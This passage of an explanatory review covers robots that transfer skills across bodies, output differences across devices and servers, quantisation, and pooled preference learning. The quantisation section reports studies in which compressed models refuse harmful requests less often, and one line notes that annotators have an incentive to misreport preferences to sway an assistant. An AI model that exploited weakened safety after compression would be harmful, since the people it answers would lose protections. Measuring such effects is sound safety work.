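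Only about one in 250 random arms passed both checks. The first check rejected the 84.4% that collided with themselves, and the second rejected 97.5% of the rest because they could not reach the test grasps. A planner then attempted two tasks in simulation with each remaining arm, and the team kept the attempts that succeeded, a little over a third.

The paper's title mentions a million manipulators, but its table of the finished dataset lists 1,029,605 recordings from 800,196 bodies, or about 1.3 recordings per body. The policy can't learn each arm in depth, so it has to learn how the right motion depends on the arm.

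### Results for a new task on a known body

Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding result for π0.7 involves a pair of UR5e arms on which the company had recorded no folding. It had recorded most of its folding on small, light two-armed robots. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table. The training data did include recordings of the UR5e arms doing other work.

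For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged about 375 hours of remote control. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, and each made three attempts without practice. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average, while π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and completed 85.6%. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the number of attempts must have differed slightly from the stated design. With about 30 attempts, chance typically shifts such a rate by about seven percentage points, so the two success rates are indistinguishable. The operators would presumably improve with practice.

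Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. Instead of copying this motion on the UR5e arms, π0.7 took hold of the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of those arms better.

The 80% figure also depended on a second model, which generates images of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. These images suggest a grasp and cloth arrangement reasonable for the robot in view, and π0.7 folded better with them than without.

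Easier transfers worked with older models too. All three generations from π0.5 to π0.7 did well at setting a table, a task that several kinds of robot had demonstrated. When a task moved from the large UR5e arms to the small two-armed robot, π0.5 did very poorly, but the two newer models did acceptably. When a shirt-bagging task moved from the small two-armed robot to a single UR5e arm, π0.7 did clearly better than both older models. The three models differ in design as well as data, so the results don't show what caused the differences in performance.

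Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They also warn that the training data is too large for anyone to rule out that it contains a related skill under another label.

Lin and colleagues tested whether HoloBrain-0.5 could transfer tasks from one robot arm, Piper, to another, Piper-X. The arms have different joint structures but the same sensors and number of joint readings. The five test tasks had been demonstrated only on Piper, though the model's training included other tasks on Piper-X. HoloBrain-0.5 completed 63.3% of the work on average, compared with 27.6% for π0 and 17.4% for π0.5. On one task, putting objects in a basket, it scored 91.5%, while π0 scored 2.0% and π0.5 scored 2.5%.

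Lin and colleagues point out that the standard π models receive no direct signal of which arm they control, which plausibly explains part of the gap. However, HoloBrain-0.5 had also trained on 1,653 hours of the company's own data from these two arms. A fair test of the joint description would compare the same model with and without that description.

### Results for a slightly changed body

Piseno and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on DROID, whose recordings all come from a Franka arm with one type of gripper. They then fitted a gripper with a different colour, shape and opening width. Each policy made 48 attempts at four kinds of task, such as picking up an object or folding a cloth, and earned partial credit for partial progress. Cloak, which hides the gripper, scored 88.0% with the original gripper and 85.1% with the new one. A policy that used the same fingertip conversion but did not hide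 the gripper fell from 89.3% to 69.0%. Hiding the gripper therefore prevented most of the loss, and lowered the score on the original robot by only 1.3 points.

Leaving out the wrist camera does not work. A policy trained only on the external camera scored 36.5% with the original gripper. The policy needs information about the object from the wrist view, and Cloak keeps that information.

Ji and colleagues tested repainting on a Franka arm with a modified gripper that had coloured pads. They fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0 on recordings of the small WidowX arm, with or without repainted versions. The repainted versions included a Franka arm with its standard gripper, so only the gripper was new. With the full set of repainted robots, OpenVLA succeeded in 75% of 40 trials and π0 in 82%. Averaged over the modified and standard grippers, repainting raised success by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0.

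### Results for a body never seen

Cloak also worked on a different arm, the YAM, where it scored 86.3% to the unmasked policy's 69.5%. On a five-fingered hand mounted on the Franka, Cloak scored 81.8% to the unmasked policy's 54.4%. The unmasked policy therefore did worse with a new hand on the old arm than with a new arm and a two-fingered gripper. Without the random changes to the outline, Cloak's score on the hand fell to 65.1%.

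The hand worked only as a two-fingered gripper, and Piseno and colleagues don't claim more. They also built a camera mount so that the hand's fingers appeared in roughly the same place in the image as the old gripper.

In simulation, Ji and colleagues tested policies on a robot arm left out of training. They took demonstrations from a Franka arm, repainted the images to show three other robots, and tested the policy on a fourth. Policies trained without repainting did poorly. Those trained on three repainted robots did much better, and in many cases rivalled a policy trained on images of the fourth robot.

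OmniAct is the largest test of this kind. Fan and colleagues kept some of the generated bodies and simulated rooms out of training, then ran 2,000 trials that paired these unseen bodies with the unseen rooms. They then tested the policy on two real arms it had never trained on, with 20 arrangements of objects for each arm.

| Policy | Simulated unseen bodies | Real Franka | Real OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
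| OmniAct | 63.0% | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| UMI with all cameras: same training data, no joint description | 57.9% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| π0.5 | 17.8% | 13 of 20 | unsupported |
| MolmoAct2, Franka version | 14.7% | 14 of 20 | – |
| MolmoAct2, YAM version | 4.4% | – | 7 of 20 |

The gap between 63.0% and 17.8% mostly reflects the training data. The held-back bodies came from the same generator as OmniAct's training bodies, whereas this version of π0.5 had been fine-tuned for the Franka. The closest comparison is with the policy that learned from the same simulated recordings without the joint description, which came within about five percentage points of OmniAct.

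On the real OpenYAM arm, the joint description seems to have mattered far more. This arm is lighter and shorter than nearly all of the generated ones, and it carried a gripper that none of the policies had trained with. OmniAct succeeded 13 times, and the policy without the description never did. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on many bodies prepares a policy for robots that resemble them, while the joint description helps with a robot at the edge of the range. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one arm and one kind of task. OmniAct also beat MolmoAct2, which had trained on this type of arm, by 13 successes to 7, but that difference could be chance.

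OmniAct also changed its movements to suit the arm. When an object was at the limit of what the Lite6, a short arm, could reach, the gripper approached from the side, about 20 degrees above the table. The OpenYAM arm could easily reach that far and grasped the object from above.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, did surprisingly well on the generated bodies. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials on three kinds of task, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct and 10.1% for π0.5. With twice as many steps, its success rate rose to 54.8%, largely because it kept trying new approaches after a failure.

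The Dream Labs offer would also belong in this group, but it is a company's statement about its own product, so it is weaker evidence than a test with published baselines and trial counts.

HoloBrain-0.5's initial training contained no data from the Unitree G1, a humanoid, but Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on a limited number of G1 demonstrations before testing it. It then completed 70.2% of three tasks, compared with 11.0% for π0.5 after the same fine-tuning. This is evidence that the model adapts quickly, not that it can control a new robot without training on it. Quick adaptation may be more useful to a company that can record a few demonstrations anyway.

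### The work left on each new robot

A success rate does not show how much work engineers did before the trials began. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), defines the embodiment gap as the gap between having models, representations or data that robots can share and using them on a particular robot.

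They map 21 systems or groups of methods along two axes. One axis shows what the robots share, from general knowledge about tasks, through objects and actions, to descriptions of the body. The other shows the main work left to do on the new robot: connecting a plan to skills the robot has, aligning the model's output with the controller, handling contact and force, or stopping safely and recovering from failure. Three researchers placed each system or group independently. All three agreed on what was shared in 16 of the 21 cases, but they agreed on the main remaining work in only 10, so the map is a rough guide.

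Aligning the interface includes matching coordinate frames, camera positions and command rates. For example, engineers still have to match OpenVLA's output actions to the new robot's controller.

Contact is difficult even when the motion is right. A policy can use a description of an arm's joints to predict that the arm will reach a cup, but not how its fingertips will press on the cup or whether they will slip. Domae and colleagues note that touch sensors would help to detect a slip, but the readings depend on where the sensors are on each robot, so they need aligning across robots too.

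None of the 21 groups is in the map's last row, which covers safe stopping and recovery. The survey concludes that stopping and recovery have not yet become a central research aim for these models, not that the problem is solved. The map's design also contributes to the empty row, because each method appears only once, at the stage where its main work remains. A method would reach the last row only if its interface and contact problems were largely settled.

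In the experiments, people often handled safety. Piseno and colleagues ended an attempt early if the robot was about to damage its hand. Fan and colleagues marked several policies as unsupported on the OpenYAM because they failed or moved unsafely on every attempt. A robot in Ben's kitchen would have to notice such problems and stop by itself.

### Will more data close the gap?

One view is that the remaining work will shrink as models train on more robots and more data. OmniAct offers the most direct support. Its success rate in simulation was 36.2% with an eighth of the training bodies, 56.5% with half and 63.0% with all of them. The gain from each doubling got smaller, but success was still rising at the full set. Removing bodies also removed their recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of bodies or the amount of data made the difference. Ji and colleagues likewise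 found that more repainted robots led to better results on robots left out of training.

The opposing view is that engineers will have to keep fitting models to each robot. Domae and colleagues cite the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who also worked on OXE-AugE. He argues that language and vision models could draw on the internet, but that there is no comparable source of camera images paired with robot commands. He thinks enough useful data will build up only once learning and conventional engineering together make robots reliable enough to put to work.

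The methods that work on unseen bodies still need a good deal of engineering. OmniAct needs an accurate description of the joints and the position of every camera. Cloak needs the same for the wrist camera, as well as a choice of fingertips and, for the five-fingered hand, a special mount. The term "zero-shot" means only that these methods need no demonstrations on the new body, and doesn't account for the hours spent on set-up.

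Much of the disagreement concerns which differences between robots a computer can easily generate. The evidence favours scale for differences that are easy to generate, such as a new arm length or a repainted gripper. Friction, pressure and the feel of a jammed part are harder to simulate and to record. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Piseno and colleagues tried an unseen robot on a task like plugging in a connector, where the right technique depends on how stiff the controller is. The claim that scale helps with such tasks is therefore still a prediction.

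Domae and colleagues suggest also recording the engineering work that goes into setting up a robot. Robot datasets mostly keep the final successful motion and discard the adjustments, failed contacts and recoveries that came before it. If laboratories kept those records, a future model might learn to do part of the set-up itself.

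## Does the same model behave the same on every phone, chip and server?

Exact copies of one model can behave differently on different phones, chips and servers. The difference is usually slight, such as a changed word in a long answer. But an app may recognise an object on one phone and miss it on another, and a compressed assistant may answer dangerous requests that the original refused.

Suppose someone points a phone at a backpack and an app names the object. The lens and sensor turn light into raw numbers. An image signal processor then corrects the colours, removes noise and sharpens edges, and each maker tunes these steps differently. The phone saves the picture in a compressed format such as JPEG or HEIF, which usually discards some detail, and the app decodes the file before passing it to the model.

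The model's arithmetic also varies between devices. A compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip and may rearrange the calculation to save time. The chip carries out those instructions with a limited number of digits. A slow chip also delivers its answer later, which hardly matters for identifying a backpack but can matter a great deal for a moving robot.

### Five phones in front of one screen

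*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) reports the first systematic measurement of these differences. The researchers mounted five phones, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S10, in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. Every phone photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. One small image-recognition network, MobileNetV2, then labelled all the photographs.

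The network's accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. Yet for 14 to 17% of the images, it labelled one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call the percentage of such images "instability".

Two devices can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. Let p be the share of images that the model gets right only on device A, and q the share it gets right only on device B. Then

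accuracy on A − accuracy on B = p − q, and instability = p + q.

If p and q are both 7%, the two accuracies are identical, but 14% of the images still give different results.

To find the cause, the team changed one stage at a time:

| What changed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone (five models) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| JPEG quality (three settings) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
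| Image-processing software (two programs) | 50.0–54.8% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system (five other phones) | – | 0.6% |

These figures don't add up to the total because the same borderline picture can change its label at several stages. Most of the unstable pictures were borderline, meaning that the network had low confidence in its label, whether right or wrong. The Galaxy took two photographs about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the network labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". But labels for repeat shots on one phone disagreed much less often than labels for shots from different phones.

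The image-processing result is less direct than the others. Phone makers don't give access to the full processing chain, so Cidon and colleagues used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as substitutes. Differences in processing can clearly cause instability of this size, but the test can't show exactly how much they caused on the five phones.

In the processor test, five other phones labelled the same stored image files. Two of them decoded JPEG files slightly differently from the rest, which explains the 0.6% instability. The instability disappeared with PNG files, which lose no detail.

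Cidon and colleagues then trained the network to ignore such differences. Let x be a photograph, x′ a second version of it, and f the network's internal description of an image just before it chooses a label. They added a penalty to the usual training loss L₀:

L = L₀ + α‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The penalty is small when both versions produce nearly the same description, and α sets its weight. Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs left 7.2% instability between the Samsung and the iPhone. With matching iPhone photographs as x′, instability fell to 3.9%, and with only ten iPhone photographs per type of object it was 4.2%. Random changes to colour, contrast and compression, combined with a slightly different penalty, gave 4.5% without any iPhone photographs. This last method is the most practical for an app developer, who can't collect pictures from every phone.

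The study reports a reduction of about 75%. This appears to be relative to the original network, because a fall from 7.2% to 3.9% is only a 46% reduction.

### Cameras and processors since 2020

Differences between phone cameras remain a problem. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a paper on improving still frames from phones' live photos, reports that manufacturers commonly train a separate model for each device. Its own model was trained on images from OPPO phones. Fine-tuning it on 60 iPhone images raised the standard measure of image quality from 20.6 to 25.4 decibels, equivalent to cutting squared pixel error by roughly two-thirds.

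The same problem affects scientific measurement. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) uses phone cameras to measure how cloudy water is, and warns that good results on the training phone don't show how well another phone will do. A software update can also change the results, so even one phone may need checking again. The study recommends photographing the same water samples with both phones. When engineers correct a sample's reading, they should work out the correction without using that sample's known value, or the correction will look better than it is.

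*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) extends the argument to factory cameras and sound. For example, if a device clips the loudest parts of a recording, the model receives a different signal from the one engineers used in testing.

The finding on processors has held up less well. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models that ran on every platform in the study. Outputs differed from the baseline platform's for 0.2% of the models on AMD hardware, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend chips and 14.1% on a Mac. These are shares of models, so they aren't comparable with Cidon and colleagues' shares of images, and a different output isn't necessarily a wrong one. But they do show that testing one small network on five phones wasn't enough to rule out processors in general as a source of differences.

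Compilers contribute to these differences. They merge and reorder operations to make a model faster, which leaves the mathematics unchanged but can alter the rounding (*ProCerDCL*, 2026). The effect depends on the task. In *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025), models that locate objects in a picture gave less consistent results across software platforms than models that assign each pixel to a category. Object detectors sort candidate boxes by score, so a tiny change in score can swap two near-equal boxes and alter which one the detector keeps.

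### How rounding changes a language model's answer

A computer rounds after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit number format precise to only two to three decimal digits. Each step of the calculation contains sums with thousands of terms. A chip divides such a sum among many small processors, called cores, and then adds their subtotals. Chips differ in their instructions and number of cores, so the software groups the terms differently on each. If engineers spread the model over several chips, each chip may also produce a subtotal, and using four chips instead of two changes the grouping again.

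The grouping can also change on a single chip. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason the same server can answer the same question differently at different times.

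*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the more common explanation that the order of additions depends on how the chip schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines points out that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most of these models, gives exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times. A language model normally has no step in which the result depends on which core finishes first. Both explanations describe the rounding the same way, and Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on which is right.

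A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

p = σ(z₁ − z₂),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. If rounding shifts the difference in scores by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.125, that is about 3 percentage points when p is 50%, but only about a tenth of a point when p is 99%.

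In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model choosing its next word gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between the two words' underlying scores (logits) had changed by 0.125, which is exactly the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step probably explains the switch.

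This is enough to change the answer even at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the two answers can drift further apart. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

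A changed step in a long calculation can lead to a wrong result. In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working, the standard deviation across the set-ups on a mathematics competition was 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. When the team used 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to zero.

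The 9-point figure comes from a test with only 30 problems, where each problem is worth more than 3 points. On 500 mathematics problems, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points. Models that answered directly also varied much less in answer length, by about 120 to 210 tokens on the competition problems, presumably because a switch has fewer chances to occur in a short answer.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities themselves varied between runs. They ran four models 50 times in each set-up on four chips, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked changed by less than 0.01%, and about 1% changed by as much as 5%. The large changes were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, as the formula predicts. Larger batches produced more variation.

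Runs varied by almost the same amount on each of the four chips. The study measured how much runs varied on each chip, so results may still differ from one chip to another. It also used one chip at a time, whereas the largest assistants need several.

There are two main ways to reduce the variation. Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which uses less memory than 32 bits throughout. Thinking Machines makes the software add the terms in the same order for every batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, it increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The fix depends on the chip and software version staying the same, so it makes answers repeatable on one server but not necessarily across different kinds of server.

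### Storing a model with fewer bits

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, is a larger and more deliberate change. A model with 7 billion numbers takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which is too much for most phones, but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

*A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of quantization. To store a group of numbers in n bits each, the computer divides the largest absolute value in the group by 2ⁿ⁻¹ to get a step size s, then replaces each number x with the whole number nearest to x/s. It replaces any result outside the range from −2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 with the nearest end of that range.

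When a computer stores the numbers −0.80, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.04 at 4 bits, the step between storable values is 0.80/8 = 0.1. It stores −8, 3, 3 and 0, which stand for −0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The second and third numbers are now equal, the fourth is zero, and the sum has changed from −0.17 to −0.20. At 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the sum is −0.169. Practical methods reduce these errors by giving each small group of numbers its own step and protecting the numbers that matter most.

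Large models lose less accuracy than small ones when compressed to fewer bits. In Song and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 60.8% on school mathematics at 16 bits, 52.8% at 4 bits and 46.5% at 3 bits. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 89.1% at 5 bits and 89.0% at 3 bits, and didn't drop noticeably until 2 bits, where it scored 84.5%. A phone owner may therefore do better with a large model at 3 or 4 bits than with a small one at 8, if the large one fits in the phone's memory.

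### Does quantisation make a model more biased or less safe?

An unchanged average score can hide many changed answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised versions of them on 13 tests of social bias. In one test of conversations, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average showed no significant change. Answers about which the original model was uncertain switched 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones, just as rounding differences between chips can change an answer when the top options are nearly tied.

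The changes were uneven across groups. In the quantised versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. The largest fall in the study, 14.1%, and the largest rise, 18.6%, came from two different models.

The 21% may overstate the effect of compression. A second language model judged the open-ended answers, and a check found that it reported too many changes on some of the tests. Some of the switching may also be ordinary variation between two runs of an uncompressed model. Neither problem explains why 4-bit versions changed so much more than 8-bit ones. Overall bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of cases at 8 bits, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

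Other studies found little sign that quantisation pushes models towards stereotypes. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found no increase in stereotyped answers in any of the three model sizes it tested, although one of its tests was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The smallest model wrote about a narrower range of subjects, and the two larger ones changed in style, using 12 to 19% more dashes. In *QuantiBias* (2026), multiple-choice bias scores stayed flat down to about one bit per number, while bias in open-ended text rose from 23.8% in a lightly compressed version (about 5 bits) to 26.6%. These results are compatible with Hua and colleagues' finding that switches went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

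The evidence on safety is more divided. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, using about 322,000 responses. They conclude that standard quantisation is usually neutral for safety. For seven of the nine models, harmful requests succeeded no more often at 4 bits than before quantisation. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature reduced consistency more than quantisation did, because vulnerable models often refused a request in one sample and complied in another.

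Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much worse results with six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of the compressed versions, the usual measures of text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Another method changed refusals by less than 3 percentage points when it kept at least about 5 bits per number.

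The method can't fully explain the disagreement, since Prasad and Pal also used AWQ for their 4-bit models. The models probably matter more. Kadadekar's largest losses were in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and in phi-2, both small and fairly old by 2026. Together, the two studies suggest that strong safety training often survives standard quantisation, but a developer can't tell from a model's writing quality whether it has. The small models that fit on cheap phones may be at greatest risk, so the people who own those phones may bear most of the loss.

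### When a server fault looks like a worse model

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's assistant Claude had gotten worse. Some shared examples of broken code. Others suspected the company of limiting the model or secretly replacing it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms: Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that the company's engineers found. One sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another, a wrong setting on TPU servers, corrupted the output of three models. The third, in the TPU compiler, disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens and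 affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

The bugs overlapped in time, and according to Anthropic's postmortem, each one "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Two people could ask the same model the same question and have very different experiences, depending on which server handled each request, so their complaints would seem to contradict each other.

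Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company's postmortem, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the faulty answers harder to find. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

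Complaints alone don't show where a fault lies. When users reported another decline in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three changes in the company's products. The servers running the model were unaffected.

### Why a slow chip changes what a robot does

A robot keeps moving while its chip calculates, so a delay changes its behaviour even if every output is identical. Suppose a robot carries out 50 commands a second. It gets through 3 commands while one chip takes 60 milliseconds to produce a new chunk of actions, and 10 while a slower chip takes 200 milliseconds. A cup on a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 1.2 cm during the shorter delay and 4 cm during the longer one, and 4 cm is enough for the gripper to miss.

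If the robot stops to wait for each new chunk, it moves with pauses between chunks, unlike the demonstrations it learned from. If it carries on with the old chunk while it waits, the two chunks may conflict. For example, the old chunk might take the arm to the left of a bottle and the new one to the right, so switching halfway can jerk the arm or knock over the bottle.

In 2025, researchers at Physical Intelligence introduced real-time chunking, a method for joining the two plans. While the chip calculates the new chunk, the robot will certainly carry out the next d commands of the old one, so the method fixes those commands as the start of the new chunk and generates only the rest. The new chunk then continues the current movement, so an arm that has started to pass the bottle on the left stays on the left.

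The original version makes this adjustment while the robot is running, which needs extra calculation and so adds to the delay. A later version moves the work into training. For each example, the computer picks a random delay d and gives the model the first d actions of the demonstration as input. The model then learns to predict the remaining actions, by maximising the average of

log π(a_{t+d}, …, a_{t+H−1} | o_t, a_t, …, a_{t+d−1}),

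where H is the length of the chunk. When the robot is in use, its software measures the actual delay and supplies the commands that the robot is about to carry out.

One trained policy can then run on both the fast chip, with d = 3, and the slow one, with d = 10, provided training included delays that long. In Physical Intelligence's simulations, the training version did better than the original at longer delays. On real robots that built boxes and made espresso, it performed about as well as the original with less computation. Neither version gives the robot newer information, so if someone moves the cup just after the camera takes its picture, the robot with the slow chip will still reach for the old position for at least a fifth of a second.

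## Why does training on everyone's feedback suit some people badly?

Ben and Cara wanted the same pan in different places, so no single policy could satisfy both. Training on pooled feedback may also fail to find the best compromise, because a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank one answer first even though another would benefit users more on average.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

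Suppose an assistant can answer a common question in two ways, x and y. For 70% of users x is better by 1 unit, and for the other 30% y is better by 4 units. One unit is one point of score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the developer asks a random user to choose, the chance of x is

0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−4) ≈ 0.517.

The reward model is trained without information about who made each choice, so it fits a single difference in scores, ln(0.517/0.483) ≈ 0.07, and ranks x above y. But the average benefit of x over y is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so y is better on average.

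| Users | Benefit of x over y | Chance of choosing x | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | +1 | 73.1% | +23.1 points |
| Minority (30%) | −4 | 1.8% | −48.2 points |
| Everyone | −0.5 | 51.7% | +1.7 points |

The reversal happens because the logistic curve σ flattens at both ends. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing x only about twice as far from 50%, and no preference can move it more than 50 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if 70% of users gain 1 unit from x, the fitted ranking stays the same however much the other 30% lose.

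Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant for university applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This helps richer students slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford university.

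### What the pooled model ranks by

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a pooled model with enough data ranks options by their Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. The equivalent for a reward model is an option's average chance of winning a comparison with the other options in the data. The proof covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as the user's type.

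An option's Borda count depends on the options it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equal groups and three responses. One group values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, and the pooled model ranks it first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses. When the third response makes up 4%, the pooled model ranks the first response highest, even though neither group has changed its opinion and neither likes the third response best.

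The researchers looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136, so the effect doesn't depend on specially chosen numbers. However, the researchers had to infer how much people valued each answer from how often people gave it.

Voters in a Borda election can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's main rival last. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators who want to influence an assistant have a similar incentive to misreport theirs.

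### The compromise nobody wants

Suppose half the people in an office like a delivery robot to stop 0.5 m away from them and half like it to stop at 1.5 m. If the robot learns a single distance d by minimising the average squared error,

½(d − 0.5)² + ½(d − 1.5)²,

it learns to stop at 1 m, which nobody asked for.

Whether that is a bad result depends on how quickly people become uncomfortable as the distance moves away from their favourite. If discomfort grows with the square of the difference, 1 m is the best single distance. If people are comfortable only within 30 cm of their favourite, 1 m suits nobody, while either of the two favourite distances would suit half of them.

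Preference comparisons can also favour a poor compromise. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups who read summaries. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But a medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons with either, so the pooled model ranks it first. Without the third group, medium summaries would lose 61% of the time.

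### How much error is unavoidable?

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, set out to prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when users belong to groups with different preferences. They measure error by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice.

Take one pair of responses, x and y. Let p_k be the chance that a member of group k chooses x, and suppose that each of the K groups makes up at least a share ρ of users. The proof compares the single model with a predictor that knows each user's group. The single model's error is higher by at least

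2ρK · Var(p₁, …, p_K),

where the variance gives every group equal weight. In the 70/30 example, the bound is 2 × 0.3 × 2 × 0.127 ≈ 0.15, and the actual gap is 0.26.

Shen and colleagues state the bound slightly differently, averaging each p_k over all pairs of responses before taking the variance. This is a flaw because if both responses come from the same language model in random order, the average is 50% for every group, so the variance is zero and the bound does not imply any extra error. Comparing the groups separately for each pair, as above, fixes this.

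The result also applies beyond Bradley–Terry models, because any model that lacks information about the user's group has the same handicap. In the 70/30 example, the pooled model's prediction that a random user will choose x 51.7% of the time is exactly right. The error doesn't always harm users. If every group prefers x and the groups differ only in how strongly, the model still ranks x first, although it predicts individual choices less well than it could.

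In one experiment, Shen and colleagues trained a single reward model on comparisons judged by nine criteria, without telling it which one applied. It matched 88% of the judgements about humour but only 33% of those about scientific rigour, which is worse than guessing. The test was hard because they had removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed. A single model trained on a much larger general collection scored 80% on average across the same criteria. Their method, which combines several reward models according to a description of what the user wants, scored about 81% after training on that collection. How much pooling reduces accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much the training data conflict.

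### Why aim for the average?

Some systems need a single policy, either because they can't tell users apart or because everyone should get the same answer on topics such as safety. Shirali and colleagues argue that such a policy should maximise the average reward across users.

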